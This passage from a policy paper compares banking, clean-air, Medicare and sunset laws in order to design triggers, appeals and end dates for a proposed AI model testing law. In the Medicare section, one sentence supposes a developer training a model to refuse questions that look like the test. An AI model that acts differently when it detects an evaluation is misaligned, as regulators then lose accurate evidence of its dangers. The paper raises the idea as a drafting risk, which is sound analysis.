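| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio, as a share of all assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
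| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must file a plan to restore capital; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator must also take further steps, such as making the bank sell shares or dismiss managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | Regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

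Falling short on any one ratio is enough, so a growing bank with 9% total capital and a leverage ratio of 3.5% counts as undercapitalised. (There was also a third ratio, which the table leaves out. Regulators later revised the categories, and OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) has the newer version for national banks.)

The scheme's limits on growth are automatic. Closure is compulsory unless the bank's regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agree on a better course and document why. Regulators may, but need not, treat a bank as if it were one category lower because of unsafe practices.

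#### The crisis of 2008

Few banks failed in the decade before 2007, so the law rarely applied until the crisis. GAO found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed and 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period. Another 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30, about one in twenty, recovered.

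The law's main purpose was to protect the insurance fund, and all 270 failures cost it money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. For the 25 banks that failed without entering the process, it was 29.1%. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, those that had gone through the process lost 1 to 3 percentage points less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That comparison probably understates the law's benefits. With only 25 banks in one group, GAO could easily have missed a modest effect. The comparison also leaves out banks that kept extra capital to avoid entering the process, which FDIC officials said was common. They also said the 90-day rule gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank's books, which led to higher bids. State regulators, who often faced pressure to wait, could point to a federal rule that required them to close the bank. A similar rule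 might help an AI official resist pressure from a large developer.

The bigger problem was using capital as the trigger, because capital falls late, after loans have gone bad. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. GAO tested other indicators and found that an increase of one standard deviation in bad loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%.

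Regulators had usually seen the trouble coming. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. Regulators had permissive powers to intervene during that time, when it could still have helped, but in many cases they did nothing or waited until the last few days. The compulsory steps came too late to do much good.

An earlier trigger would also have had drawbacks. GAO combined several indicators into a model and applied it to the banks that later failed without entering the process. In early 2008 the model gave them an average 20% chance of failing within a year, against 3% for healthy banks. That is a useful warning, but a 20% chance of failure still implies that four out of five such banks would survive the year. A regulator who restricted every bank at that level of risk would have restricted some that could have recovered by themselves.

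#### The failures of 2023

In 2011, GAO recommended that bank regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators considered the idea but did not add any such triggers, GAO told Congress in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $22.5 billion. Both had strong capital in 2022, according to GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures Here's Our Roadmap Improving Bank Oversight*, so regulators got no warning from prompt corrective action.

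GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) describes other warnings. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% from 2019 to 2021, when the median for similar banks was 33%. At the end of 2019 the Federal Reserve had 17 open concerns about the bank, including three about liquidity and risk management problems that later contributed to its failure. Its staff began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature Bank until the day before it failed.

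In its procedures, the Federal Reserve told examiners to consider the number and seriousness of open concerns, but did not specify how many were too many. Its officials argued that this let them adapt their response to each bank and to new risks. That argument is fair, and probably stronger for AI, because nobody can list all its dangers in advance. But in both crises, officials with this discretion acted late.

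The FDIC has since tried something in between. Under guidance from August 2023, an examiner who finds a serious concern repeated or uncorrected must consider escalating it, and must give managers written reasons for not doing so. A testing law could use the same idea:

> Within 30 days of the finding, the Secretary must restrict release of the model or publish the reasons for allowing it.

This leaves the decision with the Secretary, but removes the option of quietly making no decision.

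Congress has been slow to repair the banking trigger. A 2010 law required the Federal Reserve to write early-intervention rules for large bank companies, based on more than capital levels. The Federal Reserve proposed the rules in 2012 and never finished them. GAO asked Congress in 2024 to add new triggers to the statute and reported that Congress had not acted as of February 2026. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its own procedures. A drafter should not count on Congress to replace a bad trigger, even after two waves of expensive failures.

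### Ozone areas that miss their deadlines

The Clean Air Act has a more automatic consequence, though it depends on a finding that officials can delay. Congress had told the states in 1970 to clean up smog by 1975, and many areas were still over the limit for ozone, its main ingredient, in 1990. Congress then sorted those areas into five classes. As the U.S. Code's *Classifications and attainment dates* shows, dirtier areas got more time:

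| Class | Ozone, parts per million | Years to meet the standard, from November 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.121 up to 0.138 | 3 |
| Moderate | 0.138 up to 0.160 | 6 |
| Serious | 0.160 up to 0.180 | 9 |
| Severe | 0.180 up to 0.280 | 15 (17 for some) |
| Extreme | 0.280 and above | 20 |

They also got stricter rules. Within six months of an area's deadline, EPA must determine whether its air met the standard. If it didn't, the area moves up at least one class "by operation of law", with no further decision. An area whose air has become much worse can skip a class, though not into Extreme. A state that has kept its commitments and nearly met the standard can get up to two one-year extensions. Severe areas stay in their class if they fail, but large polluters there must pay fees.

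The law gives EPA almost no discretion. But an area can move up only after EPA makes the finding, and EPA has often made it late.

St. Louis was a Moderate area with a deadline of November 1996, so EPA had to make a finding by May 1997, but it did not. The Sierra Club sued, a federal judge ordered EPA to decide, and in March 2001 EPA published a finding that the area had failed. A few months later EPA withdrew the finding and gave the area a later deadline, arguing that some of the pollution came from upwind. In November 2002 a federal appeals court ruled in *Sierra Club v. EPA* that EPA had no power to do this. Two other appeals courts reached the same conclusion that year about Washington and about Beaumont, Texas. EPA moved St. Louis up to Serious in January 2003, more than five and a half years late. By May the area's air had met the standard, and EPA took the area off the list.

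The Sierra Club asked for the St. Louis finding to take effect from 1997. In *Sierra Club v. Whitman* (2002), the appeals court in Washington refused, because the states would have faced penalties for missing requirements they hadn't known applied to them. A lawsuit could therefore force EPA to make a finding, but it couldn't recover the years of stricter controls lost to the delay.

Lateness is still a problem, though a smaller one. For one group of Marginal areas with a deadline in August 2021, EPA published its findings in October 2022, eight months after they were due. The states then had less than three months, until 1 January 2023, to submit new plans. EPA's *State Implementation Plan Submittal Deadlines and Implementation Requirements for Reclassified* (2025) now sets default deadlines for areas that move to a higher classification under any current or future ozone standard, so states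 can see in advance what will be due and when.

Some states have asked EPA to move areas to a higher class early. EPA must grant these requests, and a higher class has a later deadline. In October 2023 the governor of Texas asked EPA to move Dallas, Houston and San Antonio from Moderate to Serious, ten months before a deadline they were likely to miss. EPA agreed in June 2024, which gave the cities three more years in exchange for stricter rules. Developers could likewise volunteer for the stricter tier of a testing law if it offered something they want, such as a guaranteed date for a decision. The Texas case also shows the danger of such an incentive, because residents have to wait longer for their air to meet the standard.

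The ozone record points to a general weakness of automatic consequences. If a finding imposes costs on a whole city as soon as an official makes it, everyone who wants to avoid those costs will press the official not to make it. The Secretary of Commerce would face the same pressure over a model worth billions of dollars. Under the Clean Air Act, the problem was slowly remedied because private citizens can sue when EPA misses a fixed duty.

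### The Medicare funding warning

In 2003 Congress tried to force itself to act on the cost of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Each year the programme's trustees must project how much of its spending will come from general government revenue rather than from its own taxes and premiums. The test is

(total spending − dedicated revenue) / total spending > 45%,

and the trustees apply it to the current year and the next six. In an example for 2012 in the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022), spending of $585.0 billion and dedicated revenue of $289.3 billion give a ratio of 50.5%. If the trustees project a ratio above 45% in two reports running, the second report counts as a *funding warning*.

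The President must then propose a bill within 15 days of sending Congress the next budget. Party leaders in both chambers have to introduce it within three days of session, and committees must report a bill by 30 June. If the House hasn't voted by 30 July, a member with enough support can move, after another 30 days, to force a bill out of committee. The Senate allows a similar motion and limits debate on it to two hours. But senators can block the bill itself by refusing to end debate, and neither chamber has to pass anything.

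The first warning came in 2007. When signing the law, President George W. Bush had objected that the Constitution lets Presidents decide which bills to recommend, but he still sent Congress a proposal in February 2008. Members introduced it in both chambers. In July the House voted to switch off the fast-track procedure for the rest of that Congress, and in January 2009 it did the same for the next one. The Obama administration treated the President's duty as advisory and sent no proposals.

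By April 2022 the trustees had issued eleven warnings. Presidents had answered one, and Congress had passed no law in response. The Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) reports the ninth warning in nine years.

The House could switch off the vote because each chamber controls its own rules, even those written into statute. A majority that doesn't want to vote on an AI model could quickly do the same. A forced vote is therefore most useful when a majority wants to act but a committee chair is blocking it.

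The 45% test was also a poor guide to what Congress should do. In the 2012 example, Congress could have lowered the ratio to 45% by raising payroll taxes by $32.5 billion. Those taxes pay for hospital care, which general revenue hardly supports, so the increase would have saved the general budget nothing. Congress could also have reached 45% by cutting $108.2 billion from spending on doctors and outpatient care, which does draw on general revenue. An AI developer might find a similar shortcut, for example by training a model to refuse questions that look like the test.

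### The board that never met

Seven years later, Congress tried a much tougher default in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which created the Independent Payment Advisory Board. The President would appoint its 15 members and the Senate would confirm them. *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (Hahn, Davis and Liu, 2017) explains how the board was supposed to work.

Every year the Chief Actuary of the agency that runs Medicare compared the five-year average growth in spending per patient with a target. If growth was above the target, the Board had to propose savings. If the Board sent no proposal, perhaps because it had no members, the Secretary of Health and Human Services had to write one. The Secretary then had to put the savings into effect on 15 August unless Congress passed an alternative that saved as much or discontinued the process, so Congress could no longer avoid the cuts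 by doing nothing.

The Board never acted, because spending growth never exceeded the target. Growth came close in 2016, when the actuary's figures put it at an average of about 2.2% a year, against a target of about 2.3%. The Medicare trustees expected the trigger to be met in 2017, but new data showed slower spending and higher inflation. Growth was still about 2.2%, while the target had risen to about 2.9%, and the trustees moved the expected date to 2021. Because the Board had no work to do, no President nominated any members.

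From 2013 the House switched off the Board's fast-track procedure at the start of every Congress. A doctor sued to have the Board declared unconstitutional, but an appeals court dismissed the case because any harm to the doctor depended on unforeseeable events. AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) describes almost universal opposition from the medical world. John McDonough, who helped draft the Act, pointed out in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Several ACA cost-check measures repealed, delayed* that the opponents of its cost controls were the groups that would have paid for them. In October 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that repeal would add $17.5 billion to Medicare spending by 2027. Congress repealed the Board four months later in a large budget deal.

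This is an uncomfortable precedent for a dormant approval power. While such a power is unused, the companies it threatens know who they are, and nobody can point to a disaster it prevented. The Board lasted less than eight years and was abolished about three years before its expected first use. Its record doesn't show whether the automatic cuts would have worked, since no actuary ever triggered them. It suggests that a dormant power is more likely to survive if officials expect to use it soon, or if it comes in the same package as something its opponents want to keep.

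### What made the difference

| | Condition | Who certified it | Who could sue to force action | Who bore the cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt corrective action | Capital that banks report every quarter | Bank regulators | Nobody outside had a clear route | Owners and managers of weak banks | Regulators acted, usually too late |
| Ozone classes | Measured air quality | EPA | Any citizen | States and local polluters | Areas moved up, sometimes years late |
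| Medicare warning | Projected share of spending | Trustees | Nobody tried successfully | Taxpayers, patients or providers | Many warnings, no law |
| Payment Advisory Board | Projected growth in spending | Chief Actuary | The trigger was never met | Doctors and other providers | Congress repealed it unused |

A condition that anyone can check makes evasion harder but doesn't guarantee action. The ozone readings were public, and EPA still delayed. The Medicare figures were also public, and the trustees certified them year after year. The trustees include members of the President's cabinet, so independence can't fully explain why they acted when EPA didn't. A warning is easy to issue if nothing follows from it. Drafters have more reason to worry about whether an official will make a finding when it has larger consequences.

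Citizen suits helped with that problem in the ozone cases, but a remedy that takes five years is useless for a model that its developer will replace within one. A testing law would need a short deadline and a rule for what happens if the Secretary misses it. That rule would work like a statutory hammer, for example:

> If the Secretary has not decided within 45 days of CAISI's report, the developer may release the model only with the safeguards that CAISI recommended.

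A Secretary could not then allow or block a model's release by staying silent. The clause would have to bar the developer from releasing the model during the 45 days, so it would combine a short automatic hold with a compulsory decision. On these records, that combination looks better than any of the four pure forms. The hold is short enough that officials have less reason to avoid it, and the Secretary still makes the most important decision.

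The most important factor may have been whom the trigger hurt. Prompt corrective action hurts a bank that is already weak, and healthy banks have some reason to want it closed because their premiums finance the insurance fund. The Payment Advisory Board threatened a whole industry. A hold on one AI model would hurt a single company, and its rivals might welcome it. If a finding instead activated licensing for every frontier developer, they would all have a reason to fight it together. This is an argument for triggers that act on one model at a time.

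### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A bank doesn't want to become undercapitalised, and it can hold extra capital as a precaution, at some cost to its profits. The regulators counted that caution among the law's main benefits. An AI developer is trying to make its models more capable, and a dangerous skill may arrive along with useful ones. Some developers could stay clear of a biology trigger by removing certain material from the training data. For skills such as finding software flaws, the dangerous ability is close to the one that customers pay for, so developers may have no similar way to stay clear of the trigger.

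GAO could also compare hundreds of banks to estimate how well each warning sign predicted failure, whereas AI has only a few frontier developers and, so far, no catastrophe to learn from. Nobody can say, for example, that a score of 50% on a test corresponds to a 20% chance of disaster. An AI trigger will therefore rest much more on judgment than the bank ratios do, even if the clause contains a precise number.

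Some officials and an industry group told GAO in 2011 that large banks in trouble were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. The leading AI companies resemble the large banks, and governments increasingly depend on their products. The fact that regulators apply a rule faithfully to a small bank in Georgia is therefore weak evidence that a Secretary would apply a similar rule to a company whose models the armed forces use.

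Finally, the older laws deal with harms that governments can partly undo. The insurance fund repays depositors, and air gets cleaner when emissions fall. But once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a later order won't retrieve it. This favours acting before release, on weaker evidence than a bank regulator would need, because wrongly delaying a release is easier to correct than wrongly allowing one.

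### When an activated power should end

A bank leaves the process when its capital recovers, but leaving takes longer than entering. Under the banking statute, a parent company must guarantee the bank's recovery plan until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. Similarly, to leave the ozone system, an area must meet the standard, show that the improvement comes from permanent and enforceable cuts in emissions rather than a cool summer, and have a plan for keeping its air clean.

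The Medicare warning has the opposite design. The trustees must project a ratio above 45% two years in a row to issue a warning, and a single report with a ratio below that restarts the count. The trustees projected a ratio above 45% in 2017, after three years below it, but did not issue a warning until 2018. In AI, a one-year delay could span more than one generation of models.

The test for lifting a power or duty that applies to a model should measure whether testers can get dangerous help from the model with its safeguards switched on. The test usually can't require the model to lose the dangerous capability, because safeguards make the capability harder to reach without removing it.

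The passing score for that test should be lower than the trigger. Suppose the trigger is 50% of 100 tasks, and the developer's new safeguards in fact do nothing, so that the model's true rate is still 55%. If any score under 50% ends the hold, the model has about a 13% chance of getting out on each attempt, and its developer can keep trying. Requiring four passes in a row would cut the chance to less than 0.1%, but with quarterly tests it would take a year. Requiring a score of 40% or less does nearly as well in a single test, because the useless safeguards would pass only about 0.2% of the time. A model whose safeguards had reduced the true rate to 30% would pass about 99% of the time. (For a biological weapon a sensible limit would be far lower than 40%, but the same reasoning applies.)

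Orders can also expire on a set date, as the FRONTIER Act's renewable 90-day orders do. An expiry date protects a developer from an official who never reviews its repairs. But a dangerous skill doesn't disappear after 90 days, and a busy department could let an order lapse by accident. It might be better to keep the order in force and let the developer request a new test whenever it has made a real change, with a decision due within 30 days. If the department missed that deadline, an outside assessor's result could apply until the department decided.

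If another company has already released an equally dangerous model, holding back a second one protects fewer people, and its developer will complain of unfairness. The order still should not lift automatically, because one careless release would then allow the release of every other model with the same capability. The law could let the Secretary lift the order for this reason, but should require the Secretary to explain why the second release would add little danger.

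A general power needs its own rule for deactivation. If a finding about one model activates licensing for all frontier models, repairing that model shouldn't end the licensing. The law could instead require the Secretary to decide every two years whether any new model still meets the trigger, and make the licensing power dormant again if none does.

### What a developer can contest

Banking law limits what a regulator can do to a bank on judgment alone. A regulator who wants to downgrade a bank for unsafe practices must first give it notice and a chance of a hearing. The regulator can put a bank in the lowest category, the one that leads to closure, only on the basis of its tangible equity. A testing law could likewise let an expert finding trigger a temporary hold and more tests, but allow an outright refusal only on a measured result. The drawback is that the government could then never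 refuse a model for a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

Individuals also have some protection. Under FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022), managers whom regulators have made a bank dismiss can request reinstatement, but they must show that keeping them would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover. Placing the burden of proof on the person who wants the restriction lifted would also be appropriate when a developer asks to end a hold.

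Congress gave ozone areas less room to dispute their classification. It exempted the first classification from the usual public comment process and postponed court review until EPA had acted on a state's plan. In return, EPA had 90 days to move an area whose reading was within 5% of the line between two classes. An area at 0.140 parts per million, just inside Moderate, could become Marginal because a reading 5% lower, 0.133, would fall in that class.

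A developer should be able to contest whether CAISI ran the test properly, whether the result meets the trigger, and whether a milder restriction would work. The procedure for disputed tests already covers the first two questions before the Secretary makes a finding, so a later challenge should not repeat the whole argument. Nor should it reopen whether help with biological weapons is dangerous enough to regulate, because Congress will have decided that in the statute.

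The hardest choice is whether the model stays off the market during an appeal. A developer that wins after six months may have lost much of the model's commercial value, but a court can't recall published weights if the government wins. A court might let the developer offer the model through its own servers, where it can still be withdrawn, and keep the ban on publishing the weights until the case is over.

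## Setting an end date and a renewal process

Both an order against one model and the law that authorised it can expire. The drafter of a sunset clause has to decide what ends, after how long, and what happens to unfinished tests and the secrets the agency holds. The drafter also needs some reason to think that Congress will consider renewal in time. American states have been using sunset clauses on their own agencies for fifty years.

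### Fifty years of state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Such a law sets an end date for each agency it lists and requires a review before that date. By 1982, 36 states had a sunset law, according to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a report for Congress. The U.S. Senate passed a federal version in 1978 with only one vote against, but it never became law.

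Twelve of the 36 states had stopped using their sunset laws by 1990. They blamed the cost of the reviews, lobbying by the groups affected, and disappointment that so few agencies closed. By 2002, at least 18 states had an active law and at least 13 had repealed, suspended or abandoned theirs. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) lists only five repeals, but it also counts states such as New York that only put end dates in particular statutes.

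Baugus and Bose also collected the results of 505 recent reviews in 11 states. Legislators let 104 (21%) of the reviewed boards or laws end. Ohio accounts for most of these because it reviews many small committees. Without Ohio the share is about 11%, and four of the states ended none. In a sample of 15 reports that Baugus and Bose call unscientific, seven boards or laws continued with significant changes or recommendations for change, and two ended.

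Texas has one of the most successful sunset programmes. Its agencies usually get 12 years at a time. A commission made up mostly of legislators reviews each one and recommends changes, which then go into a bill to continue the agency. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. As a result, 42 agencies were abolished outright and another 54 were abolished with their functions moved elsewhere. Since 2001, the legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations. In 2025 legislators ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill, but moved the lottery to another department.

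The commission also claims to save the state far more than it costs, though the return seems to have fallen. McMurtry quotes an estimate of $719.9 million saved for $16.9 million spent between 1982 and 2001. Baugus and Bose quote one of $783.7 million for $28.6 million over the 27 years to 2009. If the two estimates are comparable, the later reviews saved about $5 for each dollar spent, compared with more than $42 for the earlier ones. The first reviews probably dealt with the most wasteful agencies. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes a similar pattern across states, with gains that taper off about five years after adoption. Its main estimate, a 27% rise in income per person within ten years, is too large to take at face value, and it shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states.

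The state record suggests that an AI testing programme would usually survive its end date, with amendments, if it had a serious review first. This depends on someone preparing a renewal bill, which the Texas process ensures but the U.S. Congress does not.

### The argument over temporary laws

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) makes the best-known case for end dates. It recommends them for newly recognised risks, because legislators know little when they first act and may be overreacting to a frightening event. An end date makes them vote again when they know more. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in 1787 for the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for only two years at a time.

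An end date also makes a law cheaper for its opponents to accept. Suppose a developer counts each year's compliance cost at 90% of the year before's, because later costs matter less to it. If the cost is the same every year, a law that lasts *n* years counts for

1 − 0.9ⁿ

of a permanent one. That is 27% for a three-year law and 52% for a seven-year law. The discount mostly disappears if the developer expects renewal. With a 90% chance of renewal every three years, the "temporary" law counts for 79% of a permanent one, since (1 − 0.9³) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.79. A sunset is therefore a large concession only if the other side believes the law may really end.

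It is less certain that a sunset clause wins votes. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) showed 1,639 American adults a proposed law with no end date, a fixed end date, or an end date that depended on an evaluation. The end dates didn't raise support overall. Liberals became more willing to accept a conservative law if it would expire, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept a liberal one. The study surveyed the public about drug overdose and Medicaid proposals, so the result may not carry over to senators negotiating over AI, but it is a reason to doubt that offering a sunset will win their votes.

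Kysar (2011) is the strongest critic of end dates. *Lasting Legislation* argues that they let legislators extract favours from industry. If a company depends on a tax break that expires every year, it has to keep paying lobbyists and contributing to campaigns. Kysar quotes a member of Congress who, when asked why such tax breaks weren't permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" A legislator can also threaten to repeal a permanent tax break, but that threat is weaker because repeal takes a majority.

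This charge fits an access-only AI law less well than it fits a tax break. A developer that dislikes testing would want the law to expire, so a legislator seeking favours from it would have to threaten to renew the law, which takes a majority. In *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, Fagan and Faure (2012) likewise find Kysar's argument convincing for taxes but too broadly applied. Kysar's presumption against temporary laws is also weaker for emergencies and experiments, and a first testing law would be something of an experiment. But the charge becomes more serious if the law also gives developers something they value.

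Kysar's practical objections are harder to answer. Renewing expiring laws takes up legislators' time. In one study that Kysar cites, 56% of committee chairs said that renewals significantly limited what else they could do. Companies may also respond too little to a temporary rule. For example, a developer might not build a secure system for sharing model internals with CAISI if the duty to share them could end in two years.

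Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar, is more favourable. She argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society. In a separate article (Ranchordás, 2015), she suggests that regulators who can't predict a new technology should consider either temporary rules or "sunrise clauses", which set out rules before the technology arrives so that innovators can adjust. A dormant approval power works in much the same way as a sunrise clause, and a law could combine such a power with an end date for the testing duty.

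### Three security laws that ran out

#### Chemical plants

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress worried that terrorists might blow up a chemical plant or steal from one. In 2006 it created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards as a temporary programme, which it then repeatedly extended. By 2023 about 3,200 high-risk sites had to maintain security plans and admit federal inspectors.

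In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. With days left, supporters in the Senate tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The programme ended that month. Inspectors lost their right of entry, and the government could no longer require security plans or check workers' names against its terrorism database. Plants could keep their guards and fences, and the agency still offered voluntary advice. Congress had still not restored the programme in July 2025.

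#### Sharing information about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other or the government. It expired on 30 September 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down. Companies could still share information, but the Act no longer protected them for anything they newly shared.

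Congress revived the Act in the law that ended the shutdown and has since kept it going with short extensions. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse. A stopgap spending law in September 2026 moved the end date to 11 December, and in early December the Act was still due to expire then. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protection to last until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Paul, who now chairs the Homeland Security Committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

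#### Foreign surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Congress renewed it in April 2024 for only two years and widened the range of companies that must help. A further extension ran out on 12 June 2026.

Almost nothing stopped when Section 702 lapsed, because a special court approves the surveillance a year at a time and had last done so in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection may continue until that approval expires, and that companies must still cooperate. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted that lawmakers had warned for years about the danger of a lapse, but that people disagreed about what it meant when it came.

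By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to renew the authority through the annual defence bill. Civil liberties groups want to require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. Baratta (2026) points out in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, which gives supporters of the current rules a reason to act before January.

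### Renewals that added powers

#### Fees for reviewing drugs

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses them to hire staff to review new drugs. In return, the FDA commits to target times for its decisions. Its authority to collect the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the companies, consults patients and other groups, and sends Congress a proposal by 15 January of the year the fees expire.

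By 2007 the FDA's critics had a strong case for giving the agency new powers. Merck had withdrawn the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA could refuse to approve a drug, but once a drug was on sale, the agency had little power short of withdrawal. It had to bargain with companies over new warnings and generally couldn't force them to run new safety studies. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, published detailed recommendations for closing this gap.

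The company fees that helped pay for the FDA's drug reviewers were due to expire on 30 September 2007. Congress renewed them for five years and added the new powers to the same bill, which President George W. Bush signed on 27 September. The law let the FDA order companies to study a drug after approval, change its safety warnings, or carry out a plan to control its risks. The FDA could fine companies that refused.

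The renewal doesn't always bring new powers. In 2022 Congress ran short of time, dropped most of the proposed additions and renewed the fees just before they expired. It passed some of the additions three months later in a large spending law.

#### Permission to run a bank

The end date in Canada's Bank Act is more drastic, because banks may no longer carry on business if it passes without renewal. The date originally fell every ten years and since 1992 has usually fallen every five, so the finance department regularly reviews the whole Act and prepares amendments.

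A review due in 1997 led to a 2001 law that created a federal agency to protect bank customers. The 2012 renewal raised the agency's maximum fine from C$200,000 to C$500,000 and required banks to get the finance minister's approval for some large foreign takeovers. Nobody seriously expected Parliament to close the banks, so the threat of closure mainly ensured that a banking bill would pass. But passing a bill doesn't ensure a thorough revision, because Parliament has more than once since 2016 just moved the end date in a budget bill.

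### Why these renewals went differently

| Law | What a lapse stops | Who prepares the renewal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant security | Inspections and vetting | No fixed process | Ended in July 2023 |
| Cyber information sharing | Legal protection for new sharing | No fixed process | Lapses and short extensions |
| Section 702 | Little, until the court's approval expires | Intelligence agencies and committees, without a fixed timetable | Lapsed in June 2026 |
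| Drug review fees | Pay for the people who review new drugs | FDA, with industry and patients, every five years | Regular renewal, with new powers in 2007 |
| Canada's Bank Act | Banking | Finance department, usually every five years | Renewal or postponement, sometimes with new powers |

Industry support is not enough to get a law renewed. Industry badly wants the cyber law but has spent more than a year failing to get a long renewal, and the main chemical industry association supported the plant security programme, which still ended. The drug fees and the Bank Act are different because a lapse would cause obvious damage within weeks. The FDA would have to lay off reviewers, and bank customers would be cut off from their money. When the chemical programme ended, nothing visible happened the next day, so one senator could hold out without much pressure to give way.

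Regular preparation helps because it gives legislators a text to vote on and lets people who want a change know when to propose it. But the 2007 powers also needed a scandal and a set of recommendations. These five laws are a small, hand-picked group, so they are better evidence of how a renewal can work than of how often it works.

### What should end

A sunset clause in a testing law could end four different things:

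| What ends | Position the next day |
|---|---|
| The testing programme only | Developers owe a duty that no agency can accept |
| The duty to submit models | Testing continues with developers who volunteer |
| The penalties only | The duty remains, but the government can't punish a refusal |
| The whole law | The duty, the penalties, secrecy rules and any benefits to developers all end |

S. 2938 ends only the programme, which is a mistake. Ending only the penalties is less harmful but leaves developers unsure how seriously to take the duty. Some would probably keep complying. The article *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can keep affecting behaviour after it expires, even behaviour that never depended on enforcement. But a company under pressure from rivals might not wait for tests it could skip without penalty.

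Letting the whole law expire would also end the clauses that protect developers, though someone who fears permanent bureaucracy may still prefer it. If the rule against disclosing a model's source code expired along with the duty to hand it over, companies that had handed over their code would be worse off than if they had refused.

It is usually best to end the duty to submit models, along with penalties for conduct after the end date. CAISI could then return to the voluntary testing it has done since 2024. The secrecy rules should be permanent, and the definition of the agency's work should be too, or at least survive a move to another office. The Texas lottery outlived its commission because legislators moved the function separately, and Congress might similarly want to move testing from Commerce to Energy without ending it.

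The law needs to give a dormant approval power its own end date or state explicitly that it has none. If the power outlasts the testing duty, a serious incident could still activate it, but CAISI would have much less evidence for a finding. If both expire on the same date, a deadlocked Congress would be unable to renew either. Supporters of approval will want the power to outlast the testing duty, but opponents who accepted the law because it was temporary would have good reason to object if its strongest part turned out to be permanent.

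### After how long

Kysar notes that, in theory, a law should end when it starts to do more harm than good. Nobody can predict that date for AI, but a drafter can work out how much evidence each possible term would produce and how often legislators would have to vote on renewing the law.

Suppose an agency needs a year to set up compulsory testing, and the renewal debate takes up the last year. A three-year law then gives Congress one year of ordinary results to judge. Suppose also that each renewal has an independent 80% chance of passing in time. The third column below counts the renewals needed for the law to last at least 12 years:

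| Term | Years of ordinary results | Renewals needed | Chance of lasting 12 years | Cost to an opponent who expects no renewal, as a share of a permanent law's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 3 | 51% | 27% |
| 5 years | 3 | 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 7 years | 5 | 1 | 80% | 52% |

A shorter term concedes more to opponents and is riskier for supporters. Frazier's suggestion of two years would leave no ordinary results on these assumptions, though an agency that already tests models voluntarily might start faster. The three-year limit on the CAISI provisions in the Great American AI Act leaves very little evidence. A seven-year term like the one in S. 2938 gives plenty of evidence, but some of it will be out of date. A seven-year law passed in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, would have come up for renewal in 2026.

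Five years seems a reasonable compromise if the agency can update its tests and a trigger can activate stronger powers in the meantime. Without those provisions, a shorter term is easier to justify, because renewal would be the only regular opportunity to adapt the law.

The exact day a law expires also matters. The cyber law's original end date, 30 September, is the last day of the federal budget year, and the Act expired along with the government's funding. A date in late December would leave the decision to a Congress in its final weeks, and critics object to the current plan for Section 702 for this reason. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), privacy advocates say the plan's supporters are ignoring the voters who have just chosen new representatives.

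A better date would be 30 June of an odd-numbered year. By then the new Congress would have had six months to organise itself, and if it missed the date it would still have 18 months to reinstate the law. A law enacted in 2027 could run until 30 June 2033, or until 30 June 2031 if its sponsors wanted a shorter first term.

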